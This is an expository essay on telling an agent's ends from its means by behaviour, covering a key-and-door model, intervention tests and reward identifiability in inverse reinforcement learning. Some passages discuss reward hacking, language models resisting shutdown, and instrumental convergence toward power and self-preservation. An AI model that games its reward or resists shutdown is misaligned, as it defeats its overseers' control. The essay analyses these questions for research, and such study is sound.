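# Utility functions and context-dependent goals: can behaviour show which goals are ends and which are means?

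## Ends, means and goals that change with the situation

An agent pursues a terminal goal, or end, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or means, only because it helps to reach something else. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The distinction matters when inferring what an agent wants from what it does, because agents rarely act the same way in every situation. A person who carries an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday probably wants to stay dry on both days but expects rain only on Monday. An agent might also want different things in different situations, and its behaviour could look just the same. Can an observer tell a change of means from a change of ends? And can the standard model of decision theory, the expected-utility maximiser, describe an agent whose ends change?

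Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives a simple example of ends and means. Someone wants chocolate and plans to drive to a supermarket a mile away that has some. They need a key to open the car door, so they put the car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. They no longer have a reason to drive, get into the car or carry the keys, so they take the keys out of their pocket and phone for a chocolate pizza. They still want chocolate, but they have dropped every goal that was only a means of getting it from the supermarket. A neighbour who saw only the keys go into the pocket and come out again would have seen the person's behaviour change, even though their end had not.

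Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes two sources of an event's worth. Terminal worth can be judged from the event itself, whatever happens later, while instrumental worth depends on what follows or what the agent expects to follow. Adding up instrumental values therefore gives no meaningful total, because the same worth is counted repeatedly. If someone gets the car keys in order to drive somewhere for chocolate, the keys, the car and the drive all get their instrumental worth from the same chocolate.

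Means depend on expectations, so a change of belief alone can reverse them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that the drug would kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it away from her, though he would care about her as much as before.

An agent can value something for its own sake and still give it up when other ends outweigh it. In Yudkowsky's example, he would not save his sister if doing so would also cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet her life still matters to him for its own sake. Defining a terminal goal as one that the agent would pursue whatever the consequences is therefore too strong. When an agent gives something up, an observer cannot conclude from that alone that the thing was only a means.

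### Utility, policy and context

Decision theory makes the distinction precise by separating outcomes from acts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, outcomes are the objects of an agent's non-instrumental preferences and acts are the objects of its instrumental ones. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

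EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the agent's choices.

The encyclopedia's worked example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the probability falls to 0.3, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, so the walker leaves it. The choice switches at a probability of 0.5. The walker's behaviour changes from day to day with the chance of rain, even though the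 three utilities stay the same.

The ends are in the utility function, and the means are in the probabilities that connect acts with outcomes. Yudkowsky points out that means disappear in the bare formula, since each act leads straight to an outcome. They come back when a planner notices that one event reliably leads to another and aims at the earlier event, instead of working out every sequence of actions from scratch. This shortcut works only while the connection holds. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car, but wouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel to do so, because they might then be unable to drive it.

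A policy specifies how likely an agent is to take each action in each state. The walker's policy is to take the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An observer who could watch the walker indefinitely, under every forecast, could write down the whole policy, but it would not include the walker's reasons for taking the umbrella.

Context is the hardest of these terms to use precisely. It means the features of a situation that may change an agent's goals, as distinct from the consequences of the agent's actions there. The same feature can affect both. Rain changes the consequences of walking without an umbrella. It might also make another walker like holding umbrellas for reasons unrelated to getting wet, a liking that walker lacks in dry weather. Both walkers carry umbrellas in the rain, although only the second walker's goals have changed.

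### Two senses of "context-dependent goal"

The odder walker has a context-dependent goal in the strict sense, a terminal goal that an agent has in some contexts and lacks in others. Such a goal is easily confused with one that the agent always has but can seldom act on. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on which drives training is likely to leave in an AI system, distinguishes the two. Its example is a system that writes computer code and earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. If the system always cares about passing faulty tests but shows it only when there are some to pass, the essay calls the motivation "sparse". It reserves "context-dependent" for a motivation that the system has only in some contexts. A sparse motivation belongs with the chocolate example, because the end is constant and only the opportunities to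 act on it change.

The term "context-dependent goal" also has a looser usage. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, two AI safety researchers, published an unfinished dialogue about whether a very capable AI would have one goal that it pursues everywhere. MacDermott imagines an AI carrying out a six-month research project in machine learning. It plans, runs experiments and revises its ideas, all to finish the project. Breaking into a server to get more computing power would also help, but the AI sees no reason to do it. The goal of finishing the project explains why the AI ran one experiment rather than another, but not why it ran an experiment rather than attacking the server. MacDermott says he might call this a context-dependent goal too, and he groups it with pursuing a goal in some contexts but not in others because he thinks the two are similar. He also concedes that the term is confusing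 and suggests dropping it for a while.

Goals that come and go are similar to goals that explain only some choices, but an observer would detect them differently. To find a goal that comes and goes, one changes the situation and watches whether the agent starts or stops pursuing it. An observer can detect a goal that explains only some choices within a single situation, if the options there are wide enough. For example, a man might always take the shortest route to the front door and never climb out of the window, even when the window is closer. Wanting to be outside explains his route across the room, but not why he uses the door. He might have another end, such as dignity, or he may just never think of windows as exits. Gillen and MacDermott disagree about whether a highly capable agent would go on having goals of either kind, but the distinction does not depend on who is right.

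### The key and the door

A small invented example illustrates the strict sense with numbers. An agent is in a room with a locked door and a key. It takes the key, unlocks the door and leaves. Later it is in a second room, identical except that the door is open, and it walks out without taking the key.

Suppose the agent gains 10 units of utility from being outside and loses 1 for each step. The way out is 3 steps in both rooms, and fetching the key adds 2 more. Nothing is uncertain, so expected utility is the same as utility. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup. The researchers gave a language model one grid in which it needed a key to get through a door, and another in which they had removed the door but left the now useless key.

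On the simplest reading, the agent's only end is to be outside. In the locked room, fetching the key and leaving is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Without the key the agent can't get out, so the best it can do is stand still, for 0. In the open room, walking straight out is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and fetching the key first would add two steps and reduce that to 5. The key is therefore a means to getting out only in the locked room.

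Another reading gives the agent a context-dependent end. Being outside is still worth 10, but holding the key is also worth 5 for its own sake if the door was locked when the agent arrived. The 5 counts only once, and unlocking the door does not cancel it. Fetching the key and leaving the locked room then comes to 10. In the open room the key is worth nothing, so the sums are the same as before.

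| What the agent does | Only being outside matters | Holding the key is also worth 5 when the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Locked room: fetches the key and leaves | 5 | 10 |
| Locked room: stands still without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Open room: leaves without the key | 7 | 7 |
| Open room: fetches the key and leaves | 5 | 5 |

The remaining reading needs no column, because the agent weighs nothing. It follows a rule of taking the key whenever it finds a locked door, regardless of what that leads to. An agent might learn such a rule over many rooms where it worked, and then keep following it, as a driver brakes at a red light even on an empty road. *The behavioral selection model* gives an example of the same type, a robot that starts a grabbing movement when it sees rubbish near the centre of its view. The essay contrasts this with a motivation, which favours whichever actions the system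 believes will lead to a certain result. The key rule covers only taking the key, so it doesn't explain why the agent walks to the exit.

All three readings fit both rooms equally well, since under each of them the agent does exactly what it did. The reading with a single end is simpler, and choosing it for that reason would often be sensible, but the choice would rest on an assumption about agents in general and not on the behaviour in the two rooms. Asking which reading makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser doesn't help either, because some utility function will fit any behaviour if "outcome" is defined broadly enough.

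### Rooms not yet seen

The readings predict different behaviour in some rooms, so the choice between them is not a matter of taste. In a room with a locked door, a key, and a gap in the wall that is also 3 steps away, an agent that values only being outside leaves through the gap without the key, for a total of 7 rather than 5. An agent that values holding the key at 5 whenever there is a locked door takes the key first, for 10 rather than 7. An agent with the rule also takes the key, but it would do so even if the detour were 6 steps, whereas the agent that values the key at 5 would then leave it behind.

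People talk about goals largely to predict how an agent will behave in new situations. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One uses minimax, which searches the possible continuations for the move that does best against the opponent's strongest replies. The other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anybody. On Shah's account, saying that an agent has a goal is a claim about how it will behave in circumstances it has not met before, so "it is trying to win" correctly predicts what the first program does under the new rules but not what the second does.

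Whether a goal is read as an end or a means also affects how best to help the agent or respond to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them as a means to health, it should look for a healthier ice cream, since she would rather have had the ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, and an assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep serving her food she dislikes.

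With AI systems the concern is reversed, because people are watching the machine. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motivations, discusses reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Two systems that do this may behave identically during training but have different motivations. One that pursues reward as an end could be expected to find inventive new ways of getting it once it was more capable. One that acts on a bundle of separate drives, each suited to the tasks it trained on, is unlikely to pursue new strategies.

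An observer of the two rooms knows less than the calculations above suggest. The observer sees only that the agent takes the key in one room and leaves it in the other. The 10, the 5 and the penalty for each step are parts of the hypotheses, and the observer has no ready-made list of three candidates to choose from. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) accept that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them. But they point out that measures based on behaviour inherit their designers' assumptions about goals and agents, including the assumption that the possible goals can be listed.

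## What a change in behaviour shows: its amount and its pattern

An obvious way to find an agent's ends is to look for what stays the same while its behaviour varies. Means depend on circumstances, so they should change more readily than ends. The agent takes the key in the locked room and ignores it in the open room, but it gets outside both times. By this test, being outside is its end and the key is a means.

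The idea has a long history in psychology and philosophy. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, thought that psychologists had to describe acts such as greeting a friend in terms of intentions and goals. According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, his reason was that the same act can take endlessly many physical forms. In 1947 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used the word "plasticity" for an organism's ability to reach the same result by different routes in different circumstances. Kodaj builds a definition of purpose on that concept in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*.

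Psychologists often call this equifinality. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, credit Fritz Heider, in his 1958 book on how people understand one another, with treating it as a sign of a goal. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, explain that Heider thought people look for whatever stays constant behind someone's changing behaviour, and that he saw motives as especially important among these constants. He contrasted intentional action with "impersonal" causes, where a wide range of conditions leads to a wide range of effects.

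A constant end state does not show purpose by itself. *Equifinality*, an online psychology text, gives the example of a marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl. The marble's path depends on where it starts, but it always settles at the same lowest point, and nobody thinks it wants to be there. If someone glued a ridge across the side of the bowl, a marble rolling down from above would stop there, whereas a person heading for a table walks round a chair. The person differs from the marble in how their path changes when something gets in the way. *Dependable systems* quotes the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who wrote in 1981 that some systems "act as if they are goal directed" because they shift to another means when something blocks the first.

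### Why the amount of variation cannot decide

One might hope to measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on its situation, and to read a strong dependence as a sign of changing ends. The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that the agent finds itself in the locked room half the time and in the open room the other half. An observer who doesn't know which room it is in can only guess whether it will take the key, at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Telling the observer the room removes all of it:

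I(room; key) = H(key) − H(key given room) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

where H is the uncertainty in bits.

The result is 1 bit for each of three agents: the single-end agent, whose only end is to be outside; the key-valuer, which values holding the key whenever the door is locked; and the rule-follower, which takes keys on seeing locked doors regardless of the results. The results are the same because the calculation uses only how often each room and each choice occurs, and the three agents choose identically in these two rooms. Any other statistic calculated from those frequencies would also be the same for all three.

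How much behaviour varies depends heavily on how varied the circumstances are. A courier who wants only to deliver parcels might drive a different route every day of the year, all for that same end. Someone who enjoys whistling for its own sake, but only in the rain, changes one small thing about their behaviour when it starts raining, even though their ends have changed.

### When the constant element is a means

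An observer who looks for what stays the same can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose that a household robot gets a new end every morning: one day to water the garden, the next to fetch coal from the shed, the next to post a letter. Each errand takes it through the same locked door, so it picks up the key every morning. It wants the key only to open the door, but an observer who assumed that ends are constant and means vary would conclude that the key was the end and the errands were means to it.

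Here, the key is a convergent instrumental goal, which means it is useful for many different ends. *Instrumental convergence*, an online article, says that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies, and that this becomes truer as agents get better at choosing strategies. For example, two strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different moves. If the article is right, the simple test should become less reliable as agents get more capable.

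A commenter makes the argument about AI under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team of why language models sometimes resist shutdown. The commenter imagines an AI that starts each session with a different utility function. Nearly all of these functions would give it reason to gain power and preserve itself. It would keep doing both, even with no lasting end or sense of identity connecting the sessions, because it could work out the value of those means afresh each time.

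Another participant accepts that this could happen but thinks the source of the end matters a lot. If an AI adopts whatever end its instructions give it, telling it that shutdown always takes precedence might be enough to make it comply. If it keeps its own end across contexts, that instruction may fail. The two kinds of AI might therefore resist shutdown equally often but respond differently to a change in their instructions.

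Researchers disagree about how often different ends lead to the same means. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that others have used to argue that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The robot example doesn't need a general theorem, because it requires only that all the errands happen to share one door.

Leaving the door open one morning would reveal the observer's mistake about the robot. If it goes out to the garden without the key, it does not want the key in all circumstances. But this wouldn't rule out that it wants the key only when the door is locked.

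### Rooms 3 and 4

Opening the door makes the key useless and also removes the context in which the key-valuer wants it. To tell the single-end agent from the key-valuer, an observer has to make the key useless while keeping the door locked.

Room 3 has a gap in the wall, an open window 3 steps away. Only the single-end agent leaves the key behind there.

Room 4 has the same locked door and open window, but the key is further away, so fetching it adds 7 steps instead of 2. The key-valuer would now get 10 − 3 − 7 + 5 = 5 by fetching it and 7 by going straight out, so it leaves the key behind. The rule-follower still fetches it. Each pair in the table shows what the agent gets from its choice, followed by the best it could get from the alternative.

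| Room | Single-end agent | Key-valuer | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: locked door, no other way out, key adds 2 steps | takes key (5 against 0) | takes key (10 against 0) | takes key |
| 2: open door, key adds 2 steps | leaves key (7 against 5) | leaves key (7 against 5) | leaves key |
| 3: locked door, open window, key adds 2 steps | leaves key (7 against 5) | takes key (10 against 7) | takes key |
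| 4: locked door, open window, key adds 7 steps | leaves key (7 against 0) | leaves key (7 against 5) | takes key |

Each agent now has its own pattern, but the amount of variation is still a poor guide. If the four rooms are equally common, the single-end agent takes the key a quarter of the time, the key-valuer half the time and the rule-follower three quarters of the time. The variation is 0.81 bits for both the single-end agent and the rule-follower, and 1 bit for the key-valuer. An observer who went by the amount would group the single-end agent with the rule-follower, although those two behave differently in half the rooms. The single-end agent and the key-valuer differ only in room 3.

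### Five interventions

The same approach also applies beyond keys and doors. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, suggests an intuitive test for whether an action is a means, which is to ask whether we would expect to see it when the agent doesn't need it to reach the goal. Pulling the cork out of a bottle is a means of getting at the wine, so we wouldn't expect anyone to uncork an empty bottle, or a full one if all the glasses already had wine in them.

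The empty bottle removes the usefulness of the means, and the full glasses grant the end for free. An observer can also offer another route to the end, raise the price of the means, or change only what the agent believes. Applied to the locked room, with the key 2 steps away unless the table says otherwise, the five interventions give these predictions:

| Intervention | Single-end agent | Key-valuer | Rule-follower |
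|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the usefulness: the key no longer fits the lock, and the agent knows it | leaves key | takes key | takes key |
| Offer another route: a window is open | leaves key | takes key | takes key |
| Raise the price: a window is open and the key adds 7 steps | leaves key | leaves key | takes key |
| Grant the end: the agent starts outside, next to the locked door and the key | leaves key | takes key | takes key |
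| Change only a belief: the agent wrongly thinks that a curtain hides an open window | leaves key | takes key | takes key |

**Removing the usefulness.** An agent that picks up a key it knows to be useless has some reason other than the door, or no reason at all. The action may itself be the end. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that when an action has no external effect, as in dancing, adults infer that the movements themselves are the goal. Infants also seem to distinguish ends from means. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues describe earlier work in which 12-month-olds copied an adult's action when it was an end in itself but not when it was a means to something else. But a habit would also keep the agent reaching for the key, so its persistence does not show that it values the key.

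An observer can test whether a goal explains an action by offering the agent another route to that goal. The test relies on what Biro and colleagues call the principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action if the action looks like the most efficient way to reach the goal that the circumstances allow. If an agent still fetches the door key when a window is open, wanting to be outside no longer explains the action, because fetching the key is no longer the most efficient way out. But the observer has to know which routes the agent can use. A window that looks usable to an adult may be too high for a child, and an agent that ignores it may not have seen it.

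**Increasing the effort needed to fetch the key** is the only one of the five that separates the key-valuer from the rule-follower. The extra effort can be more actions instead of a longer path. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report that infants expect an efficient agent to limit both. But the observer doesn't know that the key is worth 5. If it were worth 50, the key-valuer would still take 7 extra steps to fetch it, just as the rule-follower would, and only a much larger increase in effort would separate them.

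The observer could also run a check that doesn't depend on guessing the price, by putting the key on a high shelf and leaving a chair nearby. An agent that values holding the key has a reason to use the chair, whereas an agent whose rule is to walk over and grab will reach up and miss. This repeats the test of offering another route, now treating the key as the end. The test is limited because a rule as broad as "get hold of the key by whatever works" would be hard to tell from wanting the key.

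**Granting the end.** The other interventions mostly test whether the key is a means, while this one also tests the observer's guess about the end. If the agent starts outside with the key 2 steps away, the single-end agent gets 10 by staying and 8 by fetching the key, while the key-valuer gets 10 and 13. If the agent ignores the key but sets off for a bus stop, being outside was probably a means as well, at least in part. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* includes a similar idea among its minimal requirements for purposeful behaviour. The agent has to end an action in a way that makes sense given its goal, for example by recognising success and moving on, or by giving up. The test works less well for ends that an agent can always have more of. For example, a host whose guests all have full glasses might still open another bottle for later.

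A new belief can reverse an agent's choice of means without changing its end, as with the penicillin in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. An observer could use this by hanging a curtain in the locked room and persuading the agent that an open window is behind it. The real exits are unchanged, but the single-end agent will walk to the curtain without the key.

The false belief has to be about whether the key is needed, and must not change what the agent believes about the lock. If the observer persuaded the agents that the door was open, all three would leave the key behind, for the same reasons as in room 2.

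We can also ask people directly. Yudkowsky suggests that questions like "Would you do X if Y?" can often reveal where our values come from, but he warns that misleading dilemmas make this error-prone even when people ask about their own values. Researchers have tried several of the interventions on animals, infants and language models. The DeepMind team, for example, found that the models complied when told to shut down only after finishing their task, at which point resisting would no longer have helped them finish it.

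### Redrawing the context

If the agent leaves the key behind in room 3, it seems to have a single end, because an agent that valued the key for its own sake should have taken it. A defender of the context-dependent reading could reply that the observer defined the context too broadly, and that the agent may value the key for its own sake only when the door is locked *and there is no other way out*. Room 3 has another way out, so on this version the key has no extra value there and the agent should leave without it. The revised reading fits rooms 1, 2 and 3, and it fits room 4 if the agent leaves the key there too.

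The defender can answer the other interventions in a similar way. If the agent ignores a key that doesn't fit, the context becomes "locked, with no other way out and a key that fits". If it ignores the key when it starts outside, the defender adds "and the agent is still inside". For the curtain, the defender changes "no other way out" to "no other way out that the agent believes in". A defender who is willing to keep revising the context can find one that fits every room the observer tries.

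Each of these repairs has drawbacks. The original reading made a prediction about room 3 before anyone had seen what the agent did there, and the prediction was wrong. The repaired reading gets room 3 right because the defender revised it after seeing the result. The defender also has to add conditions after each failure, while the single-end reading has needed no changes. It is also suspicious that the conditions together pick out the situations in which the key would help the agent get outside. To decide where the next context begins and ends, the defender has to work out what an agent that only wanted to be outside would do.

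The first repair also commits its defender to a testable prediction. Suppose the agent in the locked room with no window fetches the key as long as this adds fewer than 7 steps. With the 3 steps of the ordinary way out, it will walk up to 10 steps in all. On the single-end reading, being outside is worth 10. On the redrawn reading, being outside might be worth 5 and the key another 5. The observer can then move the exit in the open room further away. The single-end agent should walk up to 10 steps to get out, but the other agent should stop at 5, because the key adds nothing there. If the agent walks 8 steps, being outside must be worth at least 8, which leaves at most 2 for the key. The defender can keep lowering the key's worth or redraw the context again, but if the agent walks almost 10 steps, the key must be worth almost nothing.

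Yudkowsky describes an argument that goes wrong in a similar way. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, so a mother helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky criticises the philosopher for switching from the value of outcomes to the value of acts. The new claim would be just as true if she had stayed on the pavement, so it can no longer be used to predict what she will do.

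*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* discusses the extreme case. One could describe the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table as trying to follow that table. Shah thinks that following a table probably shouldn't count as a goal, nor should picking actions that start with the letter A, whereas something like human well-being should. But he says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory, so the objection can't be dismissed as a logical mistake. The formal results on learning goals from several environments deal with it by assuming that the agent's reward is the same in every environment.

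Redrawing the context is sometimes right. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of an ant with a parasite that makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it and become the parasite's next host. Someone who had watched only healthy ants would have to add an odd-looking condition, "infected, and at night", to their account of what ants do. But a biologist can find the parasite by dissecting the ant, without having seen it climb. The case for the redrawn key-valuer would be much stronger with similar evidence of the context, independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

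## Why one environment cannot separate ends from means

Suppose the agent's ends never change, which rules out redrawing the context, and an observer can watch it in a single room for as long as they like. The observer learns exactly how often the agent takes each action and what each action leads to, but still can't tell whether it takes the key for its own sake or for what comes afterwards. A mathematical proof establishes this for a standard model of choice and also shows how much the behaviour leaves undetermined.

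### Reward, value and choice

The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The dynamics, written T(s′|s,a), are the probabilities that action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′. They depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%.

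Reward is what an action is worth in itself, so it represents the agent's ends. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The full worth of an action adds the two together:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The first term, f(s,a), is the reward. The second is the discounted value of the state the action leads to, which is the action's worth as a means.

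An agent that always took the action with the highest Q would tell an observer very little, because its choices would show which action was best but not by how much. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, a reward that is the same for every action would fit any such behaviour, since every action would then be equally good. They study a more informative agent, which takes better actions more often but not always. This agent is entropy-regularised, meaning that at each step it gets a bonus for keeping its choice random. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the choice, which is highest when all the actions are equally likely, and V now includes these bonuses. The best policy for such an agent is

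π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ).

A larger λ makes the agent's choices more even, and as λ shrinks towards 0 the agent comes closer to always taking the best action. When λ = 1, the difference in value (Q) between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the agent takes the key with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, taking the key is four times as likely, so its Q is higher by log 4, or about 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural).

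Economists derived the same formula from a different model, in which the agent always takes the best action but random influences that the observer can't see change the payoffs from moment to moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that under standard assumptions about those influences the two models produce exactly the same behaviour. What follows therefore applies to both models.

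### One policy, many rewards

Taking logarithms of the policy formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

An observer could calculate the reward of every action from the value of every state, but behaviour does not reveal those values, so the observer has to guess them. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that the observed policy cannot rule out any guess. Whatever values the observer guesses for v, the formula gives exactly one reward for which those values are the true ones and the observed policy is the agent's best policy. The theorem requires only that the policy gives every action some chance of being chosen in every state.

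The proof compares the guessed values with the true values under the calculated reward. In the state where the true value exceeds the guess by the most, the excess is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the excess can't be positive. The same argument, applied to the state where the true value falls short by the most, shows there is no shortfall either, so the guess was right in every state.

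Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values of the n states. One of these doesn't matter, because raising every value by the same amount raises every reward by the same amount, which never affects what the agent does. The other n − 1 can change which actions count as ends.

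No other rewards fit the agent's behaviour. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar established this for their version of the model in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions. In that setting, the reward can also differ in situations that have no chance of arising under the agent's policy.

More observation would not help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows the whole policy and the dynamics. If the agent repeatedly visits every state and tries every action, the observer can estimate both by counting. The observer still cannot tell how much of an action's worth is reward and how much is value.

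### The key with two readings

A numerical version of the locked room has three states, Start, Holding and Outside. In Start, the agent can take the key, which leads to Holding, or wait. In Holding, it can go through the door, which leads to Outside, or wait. Waiting changes nothing, and both actions in Outside leave the agent there. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The observer restarts the agent many times and finds that it takes the key with probability 0.8 in Start, goes through the door with probability 0.8 in Holding, and chooses each of its two actions in Outside with probability 0.5.

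Reading A sets all three values to 0. Reading B sets them to 0 in Start and 1.54 in both Holding and Outside. Putting these values into the formula gives the following rewards:

| State and action | Probability | Reward, reading A | Reward, reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the key | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Start: wait | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Holding: go through the door | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
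| Holding: wait | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.46 |
| Outside: either action | 0.5 each | −0.69 | −0.54 |

The minus signs don't matter, because adding 2 to every reward would remove them without changing the agent's choices. The important comparison is between taking the key and waiting in Start. Under reading A, taking the key earns 1.39 more. No state is better to be in than any other, so the agent gains nothing by looking ahead and takes the key entirely for its own sake.

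Under reading B, taking the key earns the same immediate reward as waiting. The agent prefers to take it only because Holding is worth 1.54 more than Start, or 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 after discounting. Taking the key is therefore worth 1.39 more in total than waiting under both readings, so the agent takes it 80% of the time in both.

Reading B in effect moves the reward for taking the key into the future. It removes 1.39 from the moment when the agent picks up the key and adds 0.15 to every later step, indoors or out. The discounted sum of these later rewards is 1.39 at the moment of choice, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the reward comes all at once or is spread over later steps.

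The behaviour does rule out some rewards. Suppose that waiting is worth the same with or without the key, that taking the key earns no more than waiting, and that the agent wants the key only for what lies beyond the door. Holding the key would bring the agent one step closer to what it wants, so it should wait less often in Holding than in Start. It waits 20% of the time in both, so this reward doesn't fit. But any other policy would also be consistent with a family of rewards, and every such family includes a version of reading A, because the observer can always set the values to 0.

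### Reward shaping

People who train AI systems use the same mathematics for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If reward comes only at the end of a long task, learning can be very slow, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. Marklund and colleagues recount a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to steer a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to the goal. It learned to circle the goal indefinitely without arriving.

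Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An addition of this form never changes which policy is best. Any other addition might, and the designer can rule that out only by knowing more about the environment. With an addition of this form, the bicycle program would have gained reward by approaching the goal and lost the same amount by moving away, so circling would have brought no net gain.

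The last two terms of Cao and colleagues' formula have this form, with −v as the potential, so readings A and B differ by a shaping reward. Kang gives a short proof that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. Shaping changes the total worth of every action in a state by the same amount, and the agent's choice depends only on the differences between those totals. A designer can therefore use shaping to speed up learning without changing the resulting policy, but an observer can't recover the original reward from that policy.

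### Assumptions that pick an answer

Recovering a single reward from a single environment requires information that the behaviour doesn't provide. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang gives the example of Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. The fixed action there is replacing the engine, because the model already includes the cost of a new engine, which therefore doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour. Once one reward per state is known, the policy and the dynamics determine all the others.

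Kang describes this as a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences between actions. But it determines which goals the model treats as ends and which as means. If the observer fixes waiting at 0 in every state of the locked room, the formula gives 1.39 for taking the key, 9.63 for going through the door, and 0 for either action outside. On this account, the agent values taking the key and going through the door for their own sake, and places no value on being outside in itself.

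Another common assumption is that rewards depend on states, not actions. In the locked room, this also leaves only one solution, up to an added constant. If being in Start is worth 0 per step, being in Holding is worth 0.15 and being in Outside is worth 1.22. Taking the key then earns no more than waiting, and being outside is worth by far the most. Both assumptions look reasonable and fit the behaviour perfectly, but they give different answers about whether the key is a means. Kang examines a machine-learning method that relies on state-based rewards, and finds that it also needs predictable dynamics, sufficiently connected states and training that reaches an exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

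Some methods make the choice implicitly. Cao and colleagues note that many techniques for inferring rewards assume that an action's probability depends only on its immediate reward. This assumption treats the agent as short-sighted and gives every state the same value, which is reading A. A program built this way would report that the agent likes taking keys, however far ahead the agent was looking. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the family. This gives statisticians a definite target to estimate, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward.

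The other option is to collect a different type of data. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot or a few moves from two chess games. The paper suggests that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value they place on the state where it ends. A chess player who cares only about winning may still often choose the clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

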